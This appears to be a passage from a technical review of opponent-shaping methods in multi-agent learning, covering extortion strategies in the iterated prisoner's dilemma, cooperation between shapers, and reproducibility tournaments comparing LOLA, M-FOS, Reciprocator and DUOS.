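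Against a frozen Advantage Alignment agent, the new agent learned to cooperate instead, because no other strategy earned it more. This is direct evidence of shaping, since the new agent was learning during the test and its behaviour changed. The comparison with the two OpenAI models is less even, because the Advantage Alignment agent had trained on this game for many hours while they had only the instructions. The comparison shows that general ability did not protect them from exploitation, but it does not show that they would remain exploitable after similar training.

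Advantage Alignment uses the other player's rewards only during training. The trained agent's only inputs are its own hand, the messages and the results of earlier rounds.

### How far are these games from ordinary use?

These experiments were simpler than the open-ended tasks people give language-model agents, such as writing software or buying goods. The agents met one partner at a time, in short games with known rules and a numerical reward after every round. ShapeLLM's agents could answer only with a single letter. Piche and colleagues allowed each player to send one message per round, and they have not yet tested groups of more than two.

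ShapeLLM also assumes that the other agent keeps updating its weights from the games it plays. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* suggests that this could apply to models that learn continually from their interactions. An agent with fixed weights can change its behavior only in response to the text it has seen. Weis and colleagues studied that kind of adaptation, but in small recurrent networks that chose between two actions.

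Ordinary agents may also deal with many partners, each only briefly. *CoopEval*, a 2026 benchmark, tested six language models in four social dilemmas. The models consistently defected when they played only once, with or without explicit reasoning. Repeating the game led to more cooperation, but much of this disappeared when the models' partners varied. Binding contracts and mediators that made decisions for the players worked best. *CoopEval* did not test models trained to shape others, and the shaping experiments kept the same partner throughout each game. It is therefore unknown whether the reciprocity that models learn from Advantage Alignment would persist when their partners keep changing.

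## Does shaping produce cooperation or exploitation?

Shaping has produced both cooperation and exploitation, sometimes with the same method. M-FOS and COALA-PG players exploited naive learners but learned to cooperate with other shapers when their training included both kinds of opponent. The result depends on who else is learning, how fast each player adapts, and which opponents the players trained against.

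### Extortion with a fixed policy

A player in the iterated prisoner's dilemma can exploit a learner without learning anything itself. In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, Press and Dyson (2012) proved that some memory-one policies force a linear relation between the two players' payoffs, whatever the other player does. These policies are known as zero-determinant strategies, after a step in the proof that sets a determinant to zero. If v¹ and v² are the average payoffs per round in a long game without discounting, an extortionate policy enforces

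$$v^1 + 2 = \chi\,(v^2 + 2), \qquad \chi > 1.$$

Mutual defection pays −2, so player 1 gains χ times as much over mutual defection as player 2 does. Meulemans and colleagues give a formula for these policies, which becomes the following with the payoffs used here:

$$p(CC) = 1-\varphi(\chi-1), \quad p(CD) = 1-\varphi(1+2\chi), \quad p(DC) = \varphi(\chi+2), \quad p(DD) = 0.$$

The constant φ controls how strongly player 1 reacts to the last round. With χ = 1 and φ = 1/3, the formula gives tit-for-tat. With χ = 3 and φ = 0.1, it gives an extortionate policy:

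| Last round, player 1's move first | Player 1 cooperates next with probability | Change from its last move | Player 1's payoff + 2 | Player 2's payoff + 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 0.8 | −0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| CD | 0.3 | −0.7 | −1 | 2 |
| DC | 0.5 | +0.5 | 2 | −1 |
| DD | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The changes in the third column are measured with cooperation as 1 and defection as 0. Over a long game they average zero, because player 1 can't keep moving towards cooperation or away from it forever. In every row, the change is 0.1 times the difference between the fourth column and three times the fifth, so that difference must also average zero. This gives v¹ + 2 = 3(v² + 2).

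If player 2 always cooperates, player 1 cooperates in 5/7 of rounds and defects in the rest. Player 1 earns −0.71 per round and player 2 earns −1.57. Player 2 still earns more than the −2 from mutual defection, but any increase in its own payoff raises player 1's by three times as much. Full cooperation is player 2's best reply, so a simple learner learns to cooperate fully. With larger values of χ, player 1's payoff against a full cooperator approaches −0.5 and player 2's approaches −2.

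Press and Dyson add that a player with a theory of mind can do better, because the game becomes an ultimatum game for that player. The player can refuse the unequal split, as Hutter's LOLA responder sometimes did, to push the extortioner towards a fairer one.

### Choosing a learning rule

Suppose two developers each choose a learning rule for their player and receive that player's return after training. Foerster and colleagues measured most of the payoffs of this game in the prisoner's dilemma, using exact gradients. Player 1's return comes first:

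| Player 1's rule | Against a naive learner | Against LOLA | Against second-order LOLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive learning | −1.99, −1.99 | −1.54, −1.28 | −1.46, −1.46 |
| LOLA | −1.28, −1.54 | −1.04, −1.04 | −1.14, −1.17 |

LOLA earns more than naive learning against all three opponents. If one of two naive learners switches to LOLA, both gain, but the LOLA player gains about 1.6 times as much as the other. This is mild exploitation, and the naive learner's developer can end it by switching to LOLA too.

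Two LOLA players are in equilibrium among these three rules, because neither developer gains by switching to either of the others. Foerster and colleagues did not report a result for two second-order players. If each earned more than −1.14, that pairing would be a second equilibrium.

The table does not show that LOLA is an equilibrium among all learning rules, and Foerster and colleagues did not claim to have proved this. They left open whether a player using global search could exploit LOLA, and some M-FOS players later did exploit it. The table also has no row for a player that never learns, such as one using the extortionate policy above, which would earn about −0.71 if a LOLA player gave in to it completely.

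The choice of learning rule can itself be a social dilemma. In the tandem game, Hutter found that a LOLA player exploits a player using SOS. Each developer does better with LOLA whatever the other chooses, but both would do better if they both chose SOS than if they both chose LOLA.

Hutter also tested LOLA in a single-round version of Chicken where the players could predict each other's moves. The players earn 30 each if both swerve and lose 30 each if both go straight. If only one swerves, it earns 0 and the other earns 40. A LOLA player with an assumed step size of 3 averaged 33.0 against one with an assumed step size of 1, which averaged 9.8. When both used 3, each averaged about 21, close to the average of 20 for two naive learners. With large assumed steps and the Taylor expansion, both players went straight because each expected the other to swerve. In Chicken, each player wants the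 other to yield, so shaping gives them less reason to settle on mutual cooperation than in the prisoner's dilemma.

### How mutual extortion can lead to cooperation

Meulemans and colleagues offer an explanation for why shapers that extort naive learners can still cooperate with each other. They tested it with memory-one policies and exact returns.

A shaper that trains only against naive learners learns to extort them, even if it begins by always defecting. Meulemans and colleagues found that the extortion formula fitted 64 trained policies well but random policies poorly.

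If two extortioners meet and both keep the policy with χ = 3 forever, they both end up with −2, the only payoff that satisfies both players' linear relations. Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, describe this as extortioners neutralising each other.

The outcome can change if the players keep learning. If player 2 occasionally cooperates after mutual defection, it loses 1 point in that round, but player 1 then cooperates half the time. By the time the players return to mutual defection, player 2 has an expected net gain of 1.25 points from each attempt, and player 1 gains 3.75. Against a player that always defects, player 2 would lose about 1.43 points per attempt, because its policy sometimes cooperates again after being exploited. Each extortioner therefore gives the other a reason to cooperate more, and their policies become less extortionate as they do. In the experiments,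 pairs of extortioners became cooperative in this way.

This explains how extortioners can learn to cooperate, but not how agents become extortioners. Meulemans and colleagues found that groups containing only shapers stayed in mutual defection. Adding naive learners changed the result because shapers were rewarded for extorting the naive learners and for cooperating with each other.

In the mixed groups, even shapers that initially cooperated only about 1% of the time learned to shape the naive learners and later to cooperate with each other. Shapers that started with tit-for-tat abandoned it because another policy shaped the naive learners faster, but they still cooperated fully with each other. Mixed training can therefore lead to cooperation without making tit-for-tat an equilibrium.

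The same argument helps explain LOLA's success. A LOLA player simulates a naive learner that starts from the other LOLA player's current policy. After a few simulated steps, this learner still resembles the real opponent, so the update reflects both the incentive to extort and the incentive to cooperate with another extortioner. After 20 steps, the learner may differ greatly from the real opponent, and the update then reflects mainly the incentive to extort.

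Meulemans and colleagues found that LOLA players cooperated with each other when they simulated few of the opponent's learning steps but did badly when they simulated many. One of the players with 20 steps successfully extorted a new naive learner, so they had not simply learned to defect. Adding an ordinary gradient, computed against the opponent's current policy, improved their results. Looking further ahead helped a single shaper in the earlier two-number example, but here it made cooperation between two shapers harder.

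### Do in-context learners behave as the theory predicts?

Weis and colleagues used in-context experiments to test whether this mechanism requires naive learners that update their weights. Their groups contained no such learners, but the players still learned to cooperate as long as they had to work out whom they were facing. Adapting during a game made these players vulnerable to extortion, just as updating weights makes naive learners vulnerable. This supports the idea that shapers need an adaptive partner, but it weakens the earlier conclusion that they need a separate group of short-sighted learners.

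The evidence is less clear about whether cooperation lasts, since some pairs of A2C extortioners later returned to mutual defection. The theory explains why two extortioners have an incentive to cooperate more, but it doesn't guarantee that their learning algorithms will keep them cooperating. The two studies also share several authors and rely mainly on the prisoner's dilemma for this explanation. Best Response Shaping provides some separate support, because its players became extortionate without the self-play step.

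### Who gives in first?

Extortion pays only if the other player accepts the unequal split. Suppose player 2 instead plays generous tit-for-tat and forgives 20% of defections. The average payoffs per round, with player 1's first, are:

| Player 2's policy | Player 1 uses tit-for-tat | Player 1 uses extortion with χ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | −1, −1 | −0.71, −1.57 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | −1, −1 | −1.40, −1.80 |

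Extorting generous tit-for-tat lowers player 1's payoff, and a higher χ lowers it further. Chen and Fu call opponent policies with this effect "unbending". If player 2 keeps its policy fixed while player 1 learns, player 1 has a reason to reduce χ towards 1 and split the gains equally.

Resisting also lowers player 2's own payoff. It gets −1.80 while it resists and −1.57 if it gives in, so it benefits from resisting only if the extortioner changes soon enough. A learner that follows its immediate gradient may give in before that happens. Chen and Fu modelled two players adapting at different speeds, with a fixed unbending player at one extreme and a fixed extortioner at the other. In their simulations, even fast-learning unbending players could enforce fairness as long as they kept some of their resistance.

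Which player wins does not depend only on how fast each one changes its policy. M-FOS changes its policy much faster than a naive learner but still exploits it, because M-FOS plans over the whole lifetime of the interaction.

People don't always respond to extortion as simple learners do. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports laboratory experiments in which extortionate computer programs earned more than generous ones against people, provided that the games were long enough and the people knew they faced a computer. More than half of the extortionate programs averaged more than the payoff for mutual cooperation. But Chen and Fu describe other experiments where people cooperated significantly less with extortionate programs, apparently out of concern for fairness. The programs still outscored their human opponents, but the reduced cooperation lowered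 their own payoffs.

### Is shaping a form of manipulation?

One objection to opponent shaping is that it trains players to manipulate others. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* describes zero-determinant strategies as making "manipulation" possible, and the word also fits what some learned shapers do, such as M-FOS against naive learners.

The argument for shaping is that a player can sustain cooperation among self-interested learners only by influencing their incentives. If the player always cooperates, the others learn to defect. Tit-for-tat also shapes a learner's behaviour, by punishing defection. Foerster and colleagues argue that artificial agents will increasingly interact with people and with each other, and that failing to develop learning algorithms that lead to reciprocity would have disastrous results.

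This reply justifies retaliation, but an extortioner retaliates too. Tit-for-tat and extortion can come from the same formula with different values of χ, so a player's ability to punish defection doesn't show whether it will share the gains fairly. A better test compares the other player's return with what it would earn without the shaper and under an equal split. A naive learner benefited from being shaped by LOLA, which raised its return from −1.99 to −1.54. It still received less than an equal share, since two LOLA players earned −1.04 each.

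A shaper that maximises only its own return has no incentive to stop at an equal split if the other player keeps conceding. Getting it to stop there requires either opponents that make extortion unprofitable or a training objective that also counts the other player's return, as in the self-play step of Best Response Shaping.

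## How do the methods perform when others test them?

Most results on opponent shaping come from the researchers who developed each method, and the payoffs, game lengths and opponents differ too much for a direct comparison. To test several methods under common rules, Lee and colleagues reimplemented earlier shapers, checked each one against its original paper, and ran round-robin tournaments in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, matching pennies, Chicken, the Stag Hunt and the Coin Game. They also entered their own method, DUOS, so they had a stake in the result.

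### Reciprocator

One entrant, Reciprocator, shapes its opponent through an extra reward. Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024), in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, reward a player for returning help with help and harm with harm. Player 1 first estimates how much player 2's action b changed player 1's expected return, compared with what player 2 does on average:

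$$I^{2\to 1}_t = Q^1(s_t,a_t,b_t) - \mathbb{E}_{b\sim\pi^2}\left[Q^1(s_t,a_t,b)\right].$$

It estimates its own influence on player 2, I¹→², in the same way. It then keeps a running balance B, which is positive if player 2 has given more than it received, and earns an extra reward R:

$$B_t = B_{t-1} + I^{2\to 1}_t - I^{1\to 2}_t, \qquad R_t = B_{t-1}\,I^{1\to 2}_t.$$

If two players act at random with the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used in earlier sections, and only immediate rewards count, cooperating has an influence of +1 on the other player and defecting has −1. If player 2 cooperates while player 1 defects, the balance rises to 2. In the next round, player 1 gets an extra +2 for cooperating or −2 for defecting. Player 1 earns 1 point less from the game itself by cooperating than by defecting, so cooperating is better overall if the extra reward has a weight above 1/4.

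Like Reciprocator, Advantage Alignment multiplies how well player 1 has done so far by player 1's current effect on player 2. Reciprocator counts only the gains and losses that the other player caused, though, and it keeps a separate balance for each opponent. It doesn't need second derivatives or the other player's learning rule, but it does need the other player's rewards.

The Reciprocator's extra reward fades once player 2 becomes predictable, because player 2's actions no longer differ from its average behaviour. In sampled play against a naive learner, Zhou and colleagues saw the Reciprocator drift back to defection. The learner then defected more, which restored the extra reward and cooperation, and the cycle repeated.

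Zhou and colleagues ran their own prisoner's dilemma tournament with exact returns. Reciprocators earned between −1.03 and −1.06 against every opponent, close to the −1 of full cooperation. M-FOS exploited the naive learner but cooperated with LOLA, earning −1.02. Cooijmans and colleagues, another outside group, had also found that M-FOS did not exploit LOLA.

### Which results could be reproduced?

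Lee and colleagues set the pass criteria before running their checks, except for one follow-up test of COALA-PG. These were the outcomes:

| Method | Check | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| LOLA, Outer POLA | Prisoner's dilemma | Reproduced |
| M-FOS | Prisoner's dilemma, matching pennies, Chicken | Reproduced |
| M-FOS | Coin Game against a naive learner | Passed, with higher scores than published |
| SHAPER | Matching pennies | Passed |
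| SHAPER | Prisoner's dilemma | Narrowly failed; 1 of 3 runs passed |
| Reciprocator | Prisoner's dilemma | 0 of 8 runs with the paper's formula, 8 of 8 with the released code |
| COALA-PG | Shaping naive learners | Reproduced |
| COALA-PG | Training in a mixed group | Not reproduced |
| LOQA | Prisoner's dilemma | 1 of 3 runs with the paper's settings, 0 of 3 with the released code's |
| Advantage Alignment | Prisoner's dilemma | 0 of 6 runs |

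The LOQA result is weak evidence against the method. Aghajohari and colleagues claimed that a LOQA player can reach a policy like tit-for-tat, and one success in three runs is compatible with that. Their paper also gives two training lengths for this experiment, 4,500 iterations in the text and 7,000 in a figure caption. The difference could matter because they observed that the policy gets worse if training continues too long. The check does show that the published settings don't reliably produce a policy like tit-for-tat.

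The gap between the original result and the check is larger for Advantage Alignment, because Duque and colleagues reported an average over ten runs. But they released no code for this experiment and did not report its payoffs. Lee and colleagues rebuilt the method on LOQA's code and tested it with the usual payoffs, then with 1.5 added to each. Adding 1.5 doesn't change the incentives, but it makes the average payoff of random play zero, roughly what an untrained value network predicts. All three runs failed with each set of payoffs. Since the rebuilt version shares code with LOQA, a problem in that code could have contributed to both failures.

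Neither check covered the Coin Game, where both methods have their main two-player results, or the negotiation and apple-harvesting games. Piche and colleagues also got tit-for-tat from language models with Advantage Alignment, and defection when they removed the shaping term. Six failed runs are not enough to conclude that the method doesn't work, but there is currently no public recipe that works in the prisoner's dilemma.

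The failed COALA-PG check tested a more important claim, made by Meulemans and colleagues, that shapers learn to cooperate with each other if their training group also contains naive learners. The reconstruction recovered almost none of this effect, scoring 0.035 when it needed 0.5 to pass. This method has no released code either, so the reconstruction may be at fault.

SHAPER's failure is less serious because the check tested whether it could adapt to the tournament's shorter matches, rather than repeating the original experiment. SHAPER earned 2.97 per round, below the pass mark of 3.15.

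Lee and colleagues did not include LOQA, Advantage Alignment, Best Response Shaping or Meta-Value Learning in the tournaments, so the rankings omit several of the main alternatives to imagined updates.

### How DUOS learns an update rule

DUOS stands for "Discovered Update Rule for Opponent Shaping". Instead of using a hand-written rule like LOLA's, it trains one network, the meta-network, to update another network that plays the game. In the matrix games, a lifetime proceeds as follows:

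1. DUOS starts with a random memory-one policy and plays a match of 20 rounds.
2. For each of the five states, it calculates how often the state came up, how often the opponent cooperated there, and its own average reward and probability of cooperating.
3. The meta-network reads these numbers and DUOS's own payoff table. It also has a memory of earlier matches. For each state, it outputs a change of between −1 and +1 in the log-odds of cooperating.
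4. The playing network adjusts its weights to fit the new log-odds, and the next match begins.

To train the meta-network, Lee and colleagues add random noise to its outputs and reinforce the changes that lead to higher returns later in the lifetime. Let ψ be the meta-network's weights, yₖ the noisy changes after match k, and hₖ everything DUOS has seen up to then. The gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_k (G_k - b_k)\,\nabla_\psi \log p_\psi(y_k \mid h_k)\right],$$

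where G is a weighted sum of DUOS's later returns. The program plays four lifetimes from the same starting policies, and the baseline b for each is the average of the other three. This is the score-function estimator again, as in M-FOS, but M-FOS chooses whole policies and DUOS chooses changes to one. The gradient doesn't pass through the game, the opponent's learning or DUOS's own policy updates.

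At first, self-play and naive learners each make up 40% of the training, and players that almost always cooperate or almost always defect make up the rest. Later rounds add opponents trained to exploit the rule. In self-play, each copy of DUOS is rewarded with the average of both copies' returns. This rewards joint success, as self-play in Best Response Shaping also does, so cooperation between the copies does not come from purely selfish training.

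All this takes about 100 million matches for each trained rule, not counting those used to train the exploiters. The meta-network then stays fixed during the tournament.

### What could each method see?

The entrants did not all work with the same information. In the matrix games, they had the following access while playing:

| Method | Opponent's policy | Opponent's payoffs | Other help |
|---|---|---|---|
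| DUOS | No | No | Its own payoff table |
| SHAPER, COALA-PG | No | No | None |
| M-FOS | Yes | No | None |
| LOLA, POLA | Estimated from its actions | Yes | The formula for returns, and an assumed learning rule |
| Reciprocator | Yes | Yes | 2,048 unscored practice matches per update |
| Naive learner | Yes | No | The formula for returns |

DUOS thus lacked information that most of the methods it was compared with had. SHAPER and COALA-PG needed even less, because they used only their own observations, which include the opponent's actions. Lee and colleagues claim that DUOS has an advantage over these two because its learning rule is separate from its policy and can transfer to a new game. All three still need many practice opponents before they can play. LOQA, Advantage Alignment and Best Response Shaping need information about the opponent at every update.

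### The tournament scores

Each pairing in the matrix games lasted 50 matches of 20 rounds, and each pairing in the Coin Game lasted 16 episodes. A method's score is its average reward against all the other methods, including the early matches in which it was still learning. For each game, Lee and colleagues rescaled the scores so that the best entrant got 1 and the worst got 0:

| Method | Prisoner's dilemma | Matching pennies | Chicken | Stag Hunt | Coin Game | Average |
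|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUOS | 1.000 | 0.841 | 0.829 | 0.727 | 0.680 | 0.815 |
| SHAPER | 0.631 | 1.000 | 0.032 | 0.902 | 1.000 | 0.713 |
| M-FOS | 0.583 | 0.646 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.844 | 0.614 |
| Naive learner | 0.150 | 0.000 | 0.868 | 0.637 | 0.302 | 0.391 |
| LOLA | 0.659 | 0.350 | 0.690 | 0.868 | – | – |
| POLA | 0.386 | 0.708 | 0.005 | 0.925 | – | – |
| Reciprocator | 0.159 | – | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | – |

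DUOS has the highest average rescaled score, but its lead depends on Chicken. Unscaled scores in that game range only from 1.34 to 1.56 per round, and rescaling stretches this 0.22-point gap to the full range between worst and best. Over the other four games, SHAPER averages 0.88 and DUOS 0.81.

The Chicken results also show that rank can be misleading. DUOS played Chicken with the rule it had learned in the prisoner's dilemma, while SHAPER had trained on Chicken itself. SHAPER and M-FOS drove straight and DUOS did not swerve, so they mostly crashed. Lee and colleagues then trained a version of DUOS on Chicken and tested it in a field without SHAPER. It learned to swerve and earned 2.11 per round instead of 1.81, but its rank fell from first to third because swerving raised its rivals' scores even more.

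DUOS's first place in the prisoner's dilemma is more solid. It earned 2.18 per round, and LOLA was second with 1.96. DUOS did particularly well against the naive learner, but it would still come first without that pairing, by 1.93 to 1.83.

Reciprocator did much worse than in its own paper, where Zhou and colleagues found that it and a naive learner cooperated almost completely. In this test it earned 1.08 per round against the naive learner, which earned 1.93. The short lifetimes may explain part of the difference, since any method that is slow to shape its opponent loses points in the meantime.

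In the Coin Game, DUOS came third of five without shaping anyone. The game has too many states for DUOS to make a separate change in each, so its rule can only multiply the ordinary policy gradient by a number between −1 and 1, depending on which colours the players last collected. After training, this number was always between 0.99 and 1.00, which makes the method plain REINFORCE. It still beat the naive learner, which used PPO, so a good score in this game is not evidence of shaping.

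### Do different shapers cooperate with each other?

Mostly they did not. In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation pays 3 per round and mutual defection pays 1. Apart from the naive learner, the field had eight entrants, counting a second version of M-FOS that sees only recent moves. Of their 28 pairings, only two gave both players more than 2 per round, and LOLA was in both:

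| Pairing | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| LOLA and DUOS | 2.76 | 2.58 |
| LOLA and Reciprocator | 2.72 | 2.47 |
| SHAPER and DUOS | 2.13 | 1.93 |
| M-FOS and LOLA | 1.66 | 1.53 |
| M-FOS and SHAPER | 1.42 | 1.35 |
| LOLA and POLA | 1.34 | 1.39 |

These averages include the early matches, and some pairs might have cooperated eventually. For example, M-FOS and LOLA cooperated in the tournament by Zhou and colleagues, where the players had exact returns and LOLA did not have to model its opponent. But Khan and colleagues had already found that, in a larger game, SHAPER and M-FOS did little better with each other than two naive learners do. Most of these shapers had trained against naive learners and first faced other kinds of shaper in the tournament.

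Results were worse in the Coin Game, where the two players' combined score was negative in nine of the ten pairings. This means that they took more of each other's coins than of their own. SHAPER won the game, but its pairings had the most negative combined scores.

Lu and colleagues reported that a naive learner facing M-FOS in the Coin Game collected a growing share of its own coins. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, however, M-FOS mainly held the learner back by reaching coins first, while Reciprocator led the learner to prefer coins of its own colour.

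### Is DUOS really shaping its opponents?

In the prisoner's dilemma, the naive learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds in its last match against DUOS, while DUOS cooperated in 16.4%. This could happen without any shaping over time if cooperation were the best reply to DUOS's final policy. To test this, Lee and colleagues had DUOS play its final policy from the first match, without updates. The same naive learners cooperated in 14.1% of rounds by the end, and DUOS's reward per round in the last match fell from 4.39 to 1.37.

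The cooperation therefore depended on how DUOS changed its policy over time. Other fixed policies, such as tit-for-tat, can also teach a naive learner to cooperate, so the control does not show that a changing policy is necessary. DUOS benefited, but over the whole lifetime the naive learner earned 0.90 per round, less than the 1 it could have guaranteed itself by always defecting.

DUOS plays differently against copies of itself, cooperating in 93.4% of rounds over the lifetime and 99.8% at the end. It did about as well when the two copies came from separate training runs. DUOS had the best average self-play score in the tournament, but it had practised against itself with shared credit, while SHAPER and M-FOS had trained only against naive learners.

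When Lee and colleagues also trained M-FOS against other M-FOS players, it scored higher in self-play than DUOS in both the prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game. They then trained a version of DUOS only in self-play, and it scored about level with that version of M-FOS. They designed this comparison after seeing the first results. In it, M-FOS trained for about 11 times as many self-play lifetimes as DUOS in the prisoner's dilemma, while DUOS trained for about 270 times as many as M-FOS in the Coin Game.
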